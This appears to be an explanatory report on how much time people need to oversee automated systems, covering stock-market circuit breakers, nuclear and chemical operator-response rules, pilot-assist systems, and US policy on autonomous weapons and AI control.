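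The four US halts of March 2020 were market-wide, and all came under the 7 percent rule.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect. It argued that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the 7 percent threshold or the next one, at 13 percent. This argument is weak because a magnet effect would draw prices towards 7 percent before the halt, and that threshold no longer applies afterwards. The index's fall of 6.07 percent on 11 March, which did not continue to 7 percent, is more relevant evidence, but it is only one case.

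Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening at 9:30. Index futures had already reached their 5 percent overnight limit on those days, so most of the fall reflected news that arrived while the stock market was closed. On 16 March trading halted one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had completed an opening auction. These days therefore provide little evidence of how traders behave as the market nears a threshold.

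On 18 March, by contrast, the market fell for about two hours before the halt. For most kinds of security, about as many shares were on offer at the best prices in the last few minutes as in January, so buyers and sellers evidently hadn't panicked or withdrawn.

Traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, according to the World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The research used shares in companies around the cutoff for joining the S&P 500. After trading resumed, prices steadied and selling pressure eased. The study, *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, also found that trading became cheaper. The federation represents the exchanges that run circuit breakers, so it had an interest in this result.

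*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) found more mixed effects. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, as investors bought shares that had fallen heavily. Li and Yao judged that the halts helped to steady the market overall.

Some evidence suggests that halts do not steady a falling market. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, although it warned that it was hard to tell what would have happened without a halt. Hui Chen, who helped develop the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly before the halts, and that it would probably have been fine without them.

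### Why halts are hard to judge

Large falls are rare. The MWCB Working Group counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 had fallen by 7 percent or more. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, note that most researchers have therefore had to study single shares or futures, with inconsistent results. Theorists also disagree. Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that traders would hurry to trade before a halt began, while Greenwald and Stein argued in 1991 that a halt could improve trading by giving people time to gather information.

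Studying only the days with halts can also produce misleading patterns. Suppose that an index moves up or down by one percentage point at a time, with equal chances, until it either returns to the previous day's close or falls 7 percent and triggers a halt. If it is down x percent, its chance of reaching the halt first is x/7. On days that end in a halt, the chance that the next move is down is therefore

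½ × ((x + 1)/7)/(x/7) = (x + 1)/(2x)

Suppose an index moves up or down at random. On days when it falls far enough to trigger a halt, the chance that its next move is downward is 60 percent when it is down 5 percent, even though nothing is pulling it towards the threshold. After the halt, upward and downward moves are equally likely again, so the halt seems to have stopped the selling. A researcher who looked only at days with a halt could find both a magnet effect before it and a calming effect after it when neither existed.

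Comparing days with and without halts avoids this problem, but the days with halts usually had worse news. Researchers also can't compare halted shares with others trading on the same day, because a market-wide halt stops trading in all of them. In March 2020, all securities on American stock exchanges, more than 9,000 in total, stopped trading together.

### South Korea's ten halts

South Korea's exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, falls 8 percent. On 6 November 2026 it activated a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The halt began at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the market opened, following a fall in American technology shares. As on three of the days in March 2020, investors had almost no time to rush to sell before trading stopped.

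Zhao (2026), in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, counts seven of these halts between 27 May and 24 August, more than in the previous 26 years.

South Korea also has a milder stop called a sidecar. It begins when futures on the KOSPI 200 index have risen or fallen by at least 5 percent for one minute (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). For the next five minutes, the exchange suspends program trading, in which computers place orders for many shares together, in the direction of the move. Individual investors can still place ordinary orders, and futures trading continues. By 30 July 2026, the exchange had used sidecars 43 times on the KOSPI that year, exceeding the previous record of 26, set in 2008.

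Critics say five minutes is too short to change investors' minds. Orders can build up during the suspension and all arrive when it ends, and traders may hurry to sell before it starts. On 28 and 29 July, sidecars stopped program selling early in the day, but prices kept falling until they triggered market-wide halts. The United States abolished its own sidecars in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could make it harder for buyers and sellers to arrive at the right price.

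Others think the mechanism is being blamed for a fall that would have happened anyway. The KOSPI had risen 76 percent in 2025 and kept climbing until June 2026. Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics, told Lee that some correction was inevitable after such a rise, and that nobody had complained while prices were rising.

Zhao's figures give the critics only limited support. Between 27 May and 24 August there were 16 sidecars on selling but only seven market-wide halts, so more than half of the falls that set off a sidecar apparently stopped short of 8 percent, though the sidecars may not be the reason. There were also 15 sidecars on buying, and The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) reports another on 10 November. In the model, the magnet effect works only when prices fall, so the nearly equal numbers of selling and buying sidecars suggest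 that general volatility was their main cause.

South Korea may eventually provide better evidence on whether such stops work. A sidecar begins only if the futures stay past 5 percent for a full minute, so researchers could compare moves that lasted slightly less than a minute with moves that lasted slightly more. Market conditions should be similar in both groups, but only the longer moves would trigger a sidecar.

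### Funds that have to sell when prices fall

Many Koreans blame leveraged funds for the volatility. On 27 May, the exchange listed 16 funds designed to return a multiple of the daily return on either Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix. The two chipmakers make up about half of the index. To deliver that multiple, the funds have to trade near the end of every day.

Suppose a fund has $100 of investors' money and borrows another $100 to hold $200 of shares. If the shares fall 10 percent, they are worth $180, and the fund is worth $80 after subtracting the loan. A fund that promises twice the daily return must now hold $160 of shares, so it has to sell $20 worth. In general, a fund worth A that promises L times the daily return r must trade

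A(L² − L)r

A negative result means the fund must sell. Funds that bet against a share have a negative L, but L² − L is still positive, so they also buy when the price rises and sell when it falls. L² − L is 2 for a fund that targets twice the share's return and 6 for one that targets minus twice the return.

SK Hynix fell 9.9 percent on 5 June. Zhao calculates that leveraged products around the world then had to sell 4.3 trillion won of its shares, equal to 36 percent of an average day's trading. Most of the selling had to take place in a short period that normally accounts for about a tenth of a day's trading.

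Anyone could work out roughly how much the funds would have to sell. If American technology shares fell overnight, speculators could sell SK Hynix in the morning and buy it back from the funds at the close. Their early selling lowered the price further, which forced the funds to sell even more. This resembles the magnet effect, in which traders also act ahead of a rule they can all foresee.

Zhao found that, on average, 75 percent of the two companies' first-day response to American news reversed by the next day's close. The same didn't happen to other Korean shares, to these two before the funds existed, or to American shares with leveraged funds. This is strong evidence that the funds amplified price swings, although it covers only two companies and a few months.

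According to Zhao's model, SK Hynix's annualised volatility over nine weeks would have been 100 percent without the funds, instead of 136.7 percent. Typical daily moves would have been about 6.3 percent instead of 8.6 percent, so the shares would still have been extremely volatile.

The authorities have responded mainly by restricting the funds. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026) sets out the first measures, announced on 16 July. The authorities immediately suspended new listings and banned advertising. From August, investors would need at least 30 million won in cash before buying, up from 10 million won, part of which could be in other securities. From November, they would have to buy at least 20 shares at a time.

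On 28 July, the commission also asked fund managers to spread their trades over the day instead of concentrating them at the close. Zhao's simulation suggests that this would increase volatility, because speculators would still know from the overnight news how much the funds had to trade. He proposes splitting the funds' trading between the opening and closing auctions, which would nearly halve investors' losses in his model. On 24 July, Hong Kong instead let managers reduce a fund's leverage from day to day.

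The sidecar rule itself hadn't changed by 23 November, when The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported a sidecar for the second trading day in a row. These continued halts don't prove the July measures failed, because concern about the AI industry was also driving prices down.

### Choosing a trigger that people can foresee

Chen advises exchanges to set thresholds according to how much prices normally move, but this can change quickly, as it did in South Korea. The KOSPI moved by 1.0 percent on an average day in 2025, so a 5 percent trigger was five times a normal day's move. In the three months after 27 May 2026, the average was 4.1 percent, so the same trigger was only 1.2 times a normal move. A threshold that widened automatically with volatility would cause fewer unnecessary halts, but it would also allow larger falls when investors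 were most nervous.

Past prices are an unreliable guide to how often a new threshold will stop trading. If there is a magnet effect, traders will behave differently once the rule exists, and prices will reach the threshold more often than one would expect from old data. A designer who ignores this may set the threshold too close to normal prices.

The gap between thresholds matters too. In March 2020, the US thresholds were falls of 7 and 13 percent in the S&P 500. The index fell more than 9 percent on three of the four days when trading halted. If the second threshold had been only two points beyond the first and had closed the market for the day, as in China, trading would have ended early on all three days, even without a magnet effect. Instead, it continued until the normal close.

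Clapham's results suggest that keeping the threshold secret does little to stop people from acting early when pauses are short. Shortening the halt is more promising, because it reduces what investors lose by getting caught in it. Hong Kong goes further for individual shares by limiting prices instead of halting trading. When a major share moves too far within five minutes, trading continues for another five minutes within a limited price range, so investors who need to sell still have some chance to do so.

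Chen would also prefer exchanges to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on price alone. One such sign is a collapse in buy orders, like the one before the E-Mini pause in 2010. A trigger based on these signs could allow trading to continue during a large but orderly fall. However, it would be harder to define than a percentage fall in price, and if staff had to interpret the signs, this would bring back the delay that automatic halts are meant to avoid.

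## How do engineers decide how much time a person must have?

Nuclear power stations have the most explicit rules on how much time a person must have. In several countries, regulators expect a station's automatic systems to keep it safe for about 30 minutes after a serious fault without any operator action. Chemical plants often allow less time, and the pilot of a fighter aircraft diving at the ground may have only a second or two to react.

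Engineers compare the time available with the time required. They calculate the time available from the physics of the fault, as with a generator's critical clearing time. They estimate the time required by breaking the operator's task into steps and timing people in simulators. They should assign the task to an operator only if there is time to spare.

### The 30-minute principle

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that a safety system should start automatically if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes. ONR counts that time from when the control room gets a signal that the system is needed. Western European regulators count from slightly earlier, when the fault occurs. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

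Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after a fault. The operators understand the problem by minute 13 and take six minutes to start a pump, so they finish at minute 19. But the designer can't count on them to begin before minute 31 or finish before minute 37. If the pump must be running by minute 35, it has to start automatically, even though this crew would have started it 16 minutes before the deadline.

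Engineers use the 30 minutes as a design rule to make safety systems large enough. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. If emergency pumps inject 50 litres of water a second, for example, their tank must hold at least 90,000 litres to last half an hour. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes did not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

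The rule also limits what operators can stop. During the 30 minutes, they may start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to turn off one that is working correctly while sensor readings show it is still needed. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows why reactor designers worry about this. Operators misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically.

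Simple tasks can have shorter limits. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, has few possible faults to consider and always responds by stopping the crane.

### A formula for the operator's time

American engineers have a more detailed method in the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. The 1994 edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, gives minimum times that depend on how rare the event is and how many controls the operator has to use. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists these times, where n is the number of separate manipulations.

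| Expected frequency of the event | Diagnosis | Action | Total if n = 1 | Total if n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + n min | 7 min | 11 min |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + n min | 14 min | 18 min |
| Once in 100 to a million years | 20 min | 5 + n min | 26 min | 30 min |

Operators get more time for rare events because they are less familiar with them, and because the rarest events are usually the most severe. The standard also allows designers to give a task to an operator only if one wrong manipulation would not push the plant past its design limits.

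The required time depends heavily on how engineers classify an event. Lee and colleagues compare Korean and American treatments of a break in the letdown line, which carries water out of the reactor's cooling system. Korean safety analyses assumed that operators would do nothing for 30 minutes. For the American design on which the Korean plants were based, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted action after 10 minutes. The standard would give 7 minutes under the Korean classification of the event and 14 minutes under the American one.

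Lee's team argues that 30 minutes is too cautious and makes the calculated consequences worse than necessary. They work for a company that designs reactors, so they have an interest in shorter times. But assuming a longer delay does mean the plant needs larger or more automatic safety systems, which can start when nothing is wrong.

The current edition of the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) dates from 2019 and was reaffirmed in 2024. It covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking operators' response times.

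### What crews did in a simulator

Working for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the early 1980s, Beare, Crowe and colleagues tested a draft of the standard in a full control-room simulator (*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, 1982). They gave ten faults to 24 teams of operators from three power companies, and a computer recorded when each team first used a correct control. For each fault, the researchers fitted a curve to the times and used it to estimate how long 95 percent of teams would need.

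| Fault | Half of teams respond within | 95 percent respond within | Draft standard allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater pump stops | 10 s | 55 s | 5 min |
| Leak in a condenser tube | 75 s | 322 s | 5 min |
| Loss of vacuum in the condenser | 185 s | 387 s | 5 min |
| Loss of outside power | 12 s | 55 s | 10 min |
| Relief valve fails | 89 s | 350 s | 10 min |
| Damaged fuel | 7 s | 22 s | 20 min |

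Most response times were well within the draft limits, but they depended little on how severe the fault was. The fault with the most generous limit got the fastest response. Teams were slow when the fault was hard to diagnose. For the condenser leak, they had to check several instruments to find which of four condensers was leaking. For the relief valve, someone had to walk to a panel at the back to read a temperature recorder. This is a serious weakness of setting time limits by type of event, because a common fault with confusing symptoms can take longer to understand than a rare one with an obvious alarm.

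The response time for the loss of condenser vacuum exceeded its limit partly because the researchers measured it from the start of the fault, before any alarm. Even a fast response can be too late. When a controller for the reactor's water supply failed, 95 percent of teams would have responded within 69 seconds, but in eight teams' runs the reactor shut down automatically before they could bring the water level under control. One team acted after four seconds, before the alarm sounded.

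These times are for teams of three or four people, and the quickest member determines the team's time, so they would be too short for someone working alone. They also cover only correct responses. Beare and colleagues had limited data on omitted steps, but estimated that operators left steps out more than 5 percent of the time.

The NRC had assumed a lower error rate when it considered in 1982 whether to require more automation. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency expected automatic safety controls to fail once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators to fail once in 100 under stress or once in 1,000 later on. The agency called the uncertainties very large. It closed the question in 2000 without new requirements because it had decided that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

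Critics have also questioned the standard's numbers. An early NRC study noted that the draft criteria acknowledged a lack of adequate data, but that designers needed some guideline. Lee and colleagues trace the 1994 times to simulator measurements, again at the 95 percent level. But the NRC's advisers objected to adopting the standard in 1995 because they couldn't review its technical basis, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) repeats the concern.

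### Testing the people who will do the job

A plant that wants to rely on its operators can avoid some of these doubts by timing its own crews. The NRC (2016) describes how it reviews a plant's claim that its operators can act in time. Engineers calculate the time available, estimate the time required step by step, and add a margin for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. NRC staff look more closely if the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes.

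The crews then face the fault in real time, in a simulator that matches their control room. Their average time must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. Suppose engineers estimate nine minutes, set a margin of five and have 16 minutes available. If five crews take 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12 minutes, the average is nine, which meets the estimate, but the slowest crew's time plus the margin is 17 minutes. The plan fails, and the designers have to change it or consider automating the action.

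Engineers can start from the operator response times in ANSI/ANS-58.8, but the NRC warns that researchers validated those times on older analogue controls. An operator who has to find the right page on a computer screen may be faster or slower than one who reaches for a switch.

A successful test shows only what a crew can do under the test's conditions. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, which covers fires at nuclear plants, calls an action feasible if people can do it in time, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. One success in three attempts would show that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable. In a real fire, operators may find a locked door, a stiff valve or smoke that forces them to put on breathing equipment. Tests usually leave out these problems, so engineers need to add time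 for them.

At the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey, operators responding to a leak had to switch the emergency cooling pumps from a storage tank to water collected inside the plant. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure, which left them 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small leak. The simulator couldn't reproduce the hardest case, in which a valve failed to close automatically, so the crews' test times didn't cover it, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). The agency issued the notice because more plants were relying on operators instead of automatic equipment, often without enough study of what people could do.

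### When an alarm counts as a safeguard

Chemical and oil companies face the same decision when they count the safeguards on a plant. An alarm can't prevent an accident by itself, so they count it and the operator's response as one safeguard. They rate each safeguard by its risk reduction factor, which is one divided by the chance that it fails. An operator who fails one time in ten provides a factor of 10, so a tank that would otherwise overflow once in ten years would overflow once in a hundred.

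*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats an alarm response credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity safeguard. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms* (2013), some companies gave alarms no credit, while others allowed a factor of 100. A factor of 100 would mean that the instrument, the alarm and the operator together fail once in a hundred times, the same rate the NRC assumed for trained reactor operators alone. Even a factor of 10 may be too generous. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the response works 90 percent of the time.

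Someone has to be present, free to respond and physically able to do the task. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article by the consultancy The Petro Solutions, gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum for a response from the control room. This figure is a rule of thumb with much weaker support than the simulator evidence.

Conditions can also change after engineers have approved a safeguard. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010) warns that operators who have worked many extra hours before restarting a plant may make 10 or 20 times as many errors. With 10 times as many errors, an operator who normally failed one time in 50 would fail one time in five, which would cut the safeguard's factor from 50 to 5 during a restart even though the alarm and the time available stayed the same.

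### Letting the pilot go first

A machine often needs less time than a person, so it can wait until it is too late for a person to act and still prevent the harm. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which F-16 fighters have carried since 2014, works this way. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground. It waits until the last moment when recovery is still possible, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

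A simplified calculation shows how late the computer can act. An aircraft pulling out of a dive follows roughly a circular arc, so it loses a height of

v²(1 − cos γ)/a

where v is its speed, γ the angle of the dive and a the acceleration that bends its path upwards. At 200 metres a second, in a 30-degree dive, with an acceleration of four times gravity, it loses about 137 metres. A pilot who needed two seconds to notice the danger and react would fall another 200 metres first, and so would have to start from 337 metres. Between those two heights, only the computer can still save the aircraft. A real system also needs time to roll and a margin for errors in the map.

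Waiting this long reduces false actions, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have turned away before the computer acts. The pilot can also override the computer, which makes this a veto mode. Hard turns can make pilots black out, and an unconscious pilot doesn't have to do anything to be saved.

The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, because pilots might switch off a system that kept taking over the controls. There is much less public information about how often it has pulled up unnecessarily, so its interference with pilots is harder to judge than its benefit.

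### An illustrative comparison of the three modes

Where the machine can't wait, engineers must choose between approval, veto and automatic mode. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. Failing to act on a real alarm does harm M, and acting on a false one does harm F. The operator answers in time with probability q. An operator who answers in time blocks the action with probability r if the alarm is false, and mistakenly blocks it with probability s if the alarm is real.

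In automatic mode the machine always acts, so it loses something only when the alarm is false:

(1 − p)F

In approval mode, the machine misses a real threat unless the operator answers in time and says yes. It acts on a false alarm only if the operator answers and wrongly approves:

pM(1 − q(1 − s)) + (1 − p)Fq(1 − r)

In veto mode, it misses a real threat only if the operator wrongly stops it, and acts on a false alarm unless the operator stops it in time:

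pMqs + (1 − p)F(1 − qr)

Suppose that both errors cost 10, and that an operator who answers blocks 80 percent of false alarms and 5 percent of real ones. The expected losses per alarm are:

| Chance the alarm is real | Chance of an answer in time | Automatic | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
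| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

As q falls to zero, the loss with approval becomes pM, because the system never acts, and the loss with a veto becomes (1 − p)F, because it always acts.

When most alarms are false, requiring approval leads to smaller losses than the other modes, but larger losses than switching the machine off. If one alarm in ten is real, the average loss per alarm is 1.0 with the machine off and 1.4 with approval when the operator answers half the time. False alarms are so common that the harm from approving a fifth of them outweighs the benefit of stopping real threats. An operator who answered more often with the same judgement would do even worse. Such a system needs a better sensor or a better-informed operator before it needs faster responses from the operator.

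Subtracting the veto formula from the approval formula gives

(1 − q)(pM − (1 − p)F)

Approval is therefore better whenever (1 − p)F is greater than pM, whatever the values of q, r and s. Doing nothing is better than acting automatically under the same condition, so a designer should decide what the machine ought to do if nobody answers and choose the mode that does it. The operator's speed determines only how much harm a wrong choice does.

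The best mode can change with the situation even if the equipment stays the same. A Patriot battery under heavy missile attack may get mostly real alarms, but in Iraq in 2003 friendly aircraft and false tracks far outnumbered enemy missiles. The relative harm of each kind of error matters just as much. If a missed action does 100 times as much harm as a false one, veto mode is better once about one alarm in a hundred is real.

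Adding a person to an automatic system doesn't always improve it. If blocking a real response and allowing a false one do equal harm, the veto helps only while p is below r/(r + s), or about 94 percent for this operator. Above that, the veto does more harm by blocking real responses than it prevents by blocking false ones.

The model assumes, among other things, that the action always works, that people judge equally well in each mode, and that they answer false alarms as quickly as real ones. Designers also rarely know p with any confidence. The model is more useful for finding which of its inputs matters most than for settling a close decision.

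### Ways to avoid the choice

Earlier detection gives the operator more time without making the machine more independent. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, advises setting the alarms on a fuel tank according to how fast the tank fills and how long operators take to respond. If a tank with a surface area of 500 square metres fills at 600 cubic metres an hour, the level rises two centimetres a minute. If the operator needs 15 minutes to respond and the valve takes another five to close, the alarm must be at least 40 centimetres below the top. Halving the flow near the end would double the time available.

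An early alarm gives people time to act only if its sensor works. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, a petrol tank had a gauge for staff to watch and a separate switch meant to stop the filling automatically, according to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*. Neither prevented the tank from overflowing, and the vapour exploded.

A machine can take a reversible holding action at once, such as stopping the flow into a tank or halting trading, while people decide what to do next. In the model, suppose that a holding action prevents all the harm but causes a loss of 0.5 at every alarm, real or false. In every row of the table, that is less than the loss from any of the three modes. This works only if a safe pause exists, as it does for a fuel tank but not for an incoming missile.

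**Narrowing the conditions for automatic action** leaves the clear cases to the machine and the doubtful ones to people. Suppose half of all alarms are real and the operator answers half of them in time. Approval and veto mode then both lose 3.1 per alarm. If an extra check sorted the alarms into two equal groups, one 90 percent real and the other 10 percent real, using veto mode for the first group and approval for the second would reduce the average loss to 1.1. The check has to use different evidence from the original alarm, or it may repeat the same mistake.

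**Permission in advance** moves the human decision to a time when there is no hurry. A commander might allow automatic fire in one sector for half an hour, after checking that no friendly aircraft should be there. The permission needs to expire because the check gets out of date. If friendly aircraft enter the sector unexpectedly at random, once every 50 hours on average, the chance that at least one does so in T hours is

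1 − e^(−T/50)

The risk is about 1 percent for half an hour and 38 percent for a full day. A smaller sector reduces the risk in the same way. The commander also needs a quick way to withdraw the permission if plans change, such as when a damaged aircraft has to return early.

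## What do rules on weapons and AI require when approval would come too late?

No general American rule requires a person to approve each shot a weapon fires, although officials and world leaders often refer to one. Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote the policy, explains this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The main rules on weapons and civilian AI instead require that people can understand a system, limit what it does and stop it. They rarely specify how much time people must have to do so.

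### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting group, describes the January 2023 edition as the directive's first major update. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous when its crew must approve each launch and autonomous when the crew can only veto launches.

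The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgement by approving a particular shot, or by deciding where to switch a weapon on, what it may attack and when it must stop.

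More specific provisions require a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. When no one responds, the weapon may therefore keep firing within those limits but must stop outside them, as if its permission had expired.

The armed services must also test each weapon against realistic countermeasures and certify that its operators have the training to use judgement. Controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system performs itself. The earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required only that trained operators could readily understand the controls. The new wording addresses the kind of confusion that apparently led to the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003.

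The 2012 edition required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure the weapons would not start choosing their own targets if they lost contact. The policy section of the 2023 edition leaves this rule out. The change may matter less than it seems, because a weapon meant to choose its own targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous.

The directive also requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the weapon's purpose, since preventing every one would mean never firing. It gives no figure for that level, and a single figure could hardly suit both a gun that fires at mortar shells and a missile that can reach an airliner.

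### Defences that skip the senior review

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some weapons that have to respond quickly. An autonomous weapon that defends a base or ship can skip this review if:

- an operator supervises it and can end an engagement
- it selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment, and not people
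- it provides local defence for a base with personnel, or for a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board
- its purpose is to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks"

The glossary defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation", so the exemption doesn't depend on a measured number of seconds. The 2023 edition also widened it.

| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything except people | Materiel |
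| Defence of bases | Bases with people | Also covers networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Defence of crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft | By weapons on board | By weapons on board or networked ones |
| Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt, with no condition that the attack be time-critical |

Lack of time alone hardly justifies the exemption in the last row. A slow drone approaching an uncrewed boat might leave several minutes for approval, and no crew would die if approval came late. The better argument is probably that the boat may lose contact with distant operators, but they would also need that contact to supervise it.

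A ship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode appears to meet all the conditions, and so does Patriot when it defends a base against ballistic missiles. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the Pentagon's definitions because many existing weapons fit more than one of them, depending on their mode, and gives C-RAM as an example. This ambiguity matters little for the senior review, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous.

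A harder case is a weapon that could work by itself but isn't meant to. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that only policy keeps some of these weapons semi-autonomous. The directive's definition depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, so new orders could remove the need for human approval without any change to the equipment. The change would require the senior review, unless an exemption applied, but somebody would have to recognise it first.

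Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders need senior approval to use it for another purpose, such as firing a ship's missile-defence gun at vehicles on shore.

The most demanding condition is supervision. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This resembles the latency condition but sets no time limit. Suppose a gun takes five seconds to engage each target, and an operator needs 12 seconds to recognise a mistake and stop it. By then the gun will have finished two engagements and started a third. That is probably soon enough if the gun was firing at birds misidentified as mortar shells, but too late if the first target was a helicopter.

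The limit to materiel wouldn't settle that case, since a helicopter is equipment even with a crew inside. It also wouldn't have protected the British Tornado that the Patriot system labelled as a missile in 2003.

### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new edition, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide.

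The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action when necessary. A crew that can veto the system's actions would meet that definition, and a commander who can only switch the system off after its first mistake might meet it too.

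DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would protect American and allied forces if the new version compressed testing, sped up fielding or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. Testing is especially important for the fastest defences because it is one of the few stages when people have time to find a bad rule. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not have rewritten the computer's overly broad criteria in a minute.

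Congress may put parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that emphasises human judgement but also urges the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons and AI as much as it can. Much of its language follows an earlier bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require a way for people to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the committee's bill doesn't explain what human judgement would involve. However, the committee's bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, which could eventually show how often supervision fails.

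### Anthropic, the Pentagon and a hypothetical missile

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to allow two uses, one of them in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon wasn't publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was mainly about future use.

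The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what Amodei said about missile defence. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Pentagon officials had asked whether they could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile headed for the United States. A defence official said Amodei answered that they could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. No public record shows which account is right.

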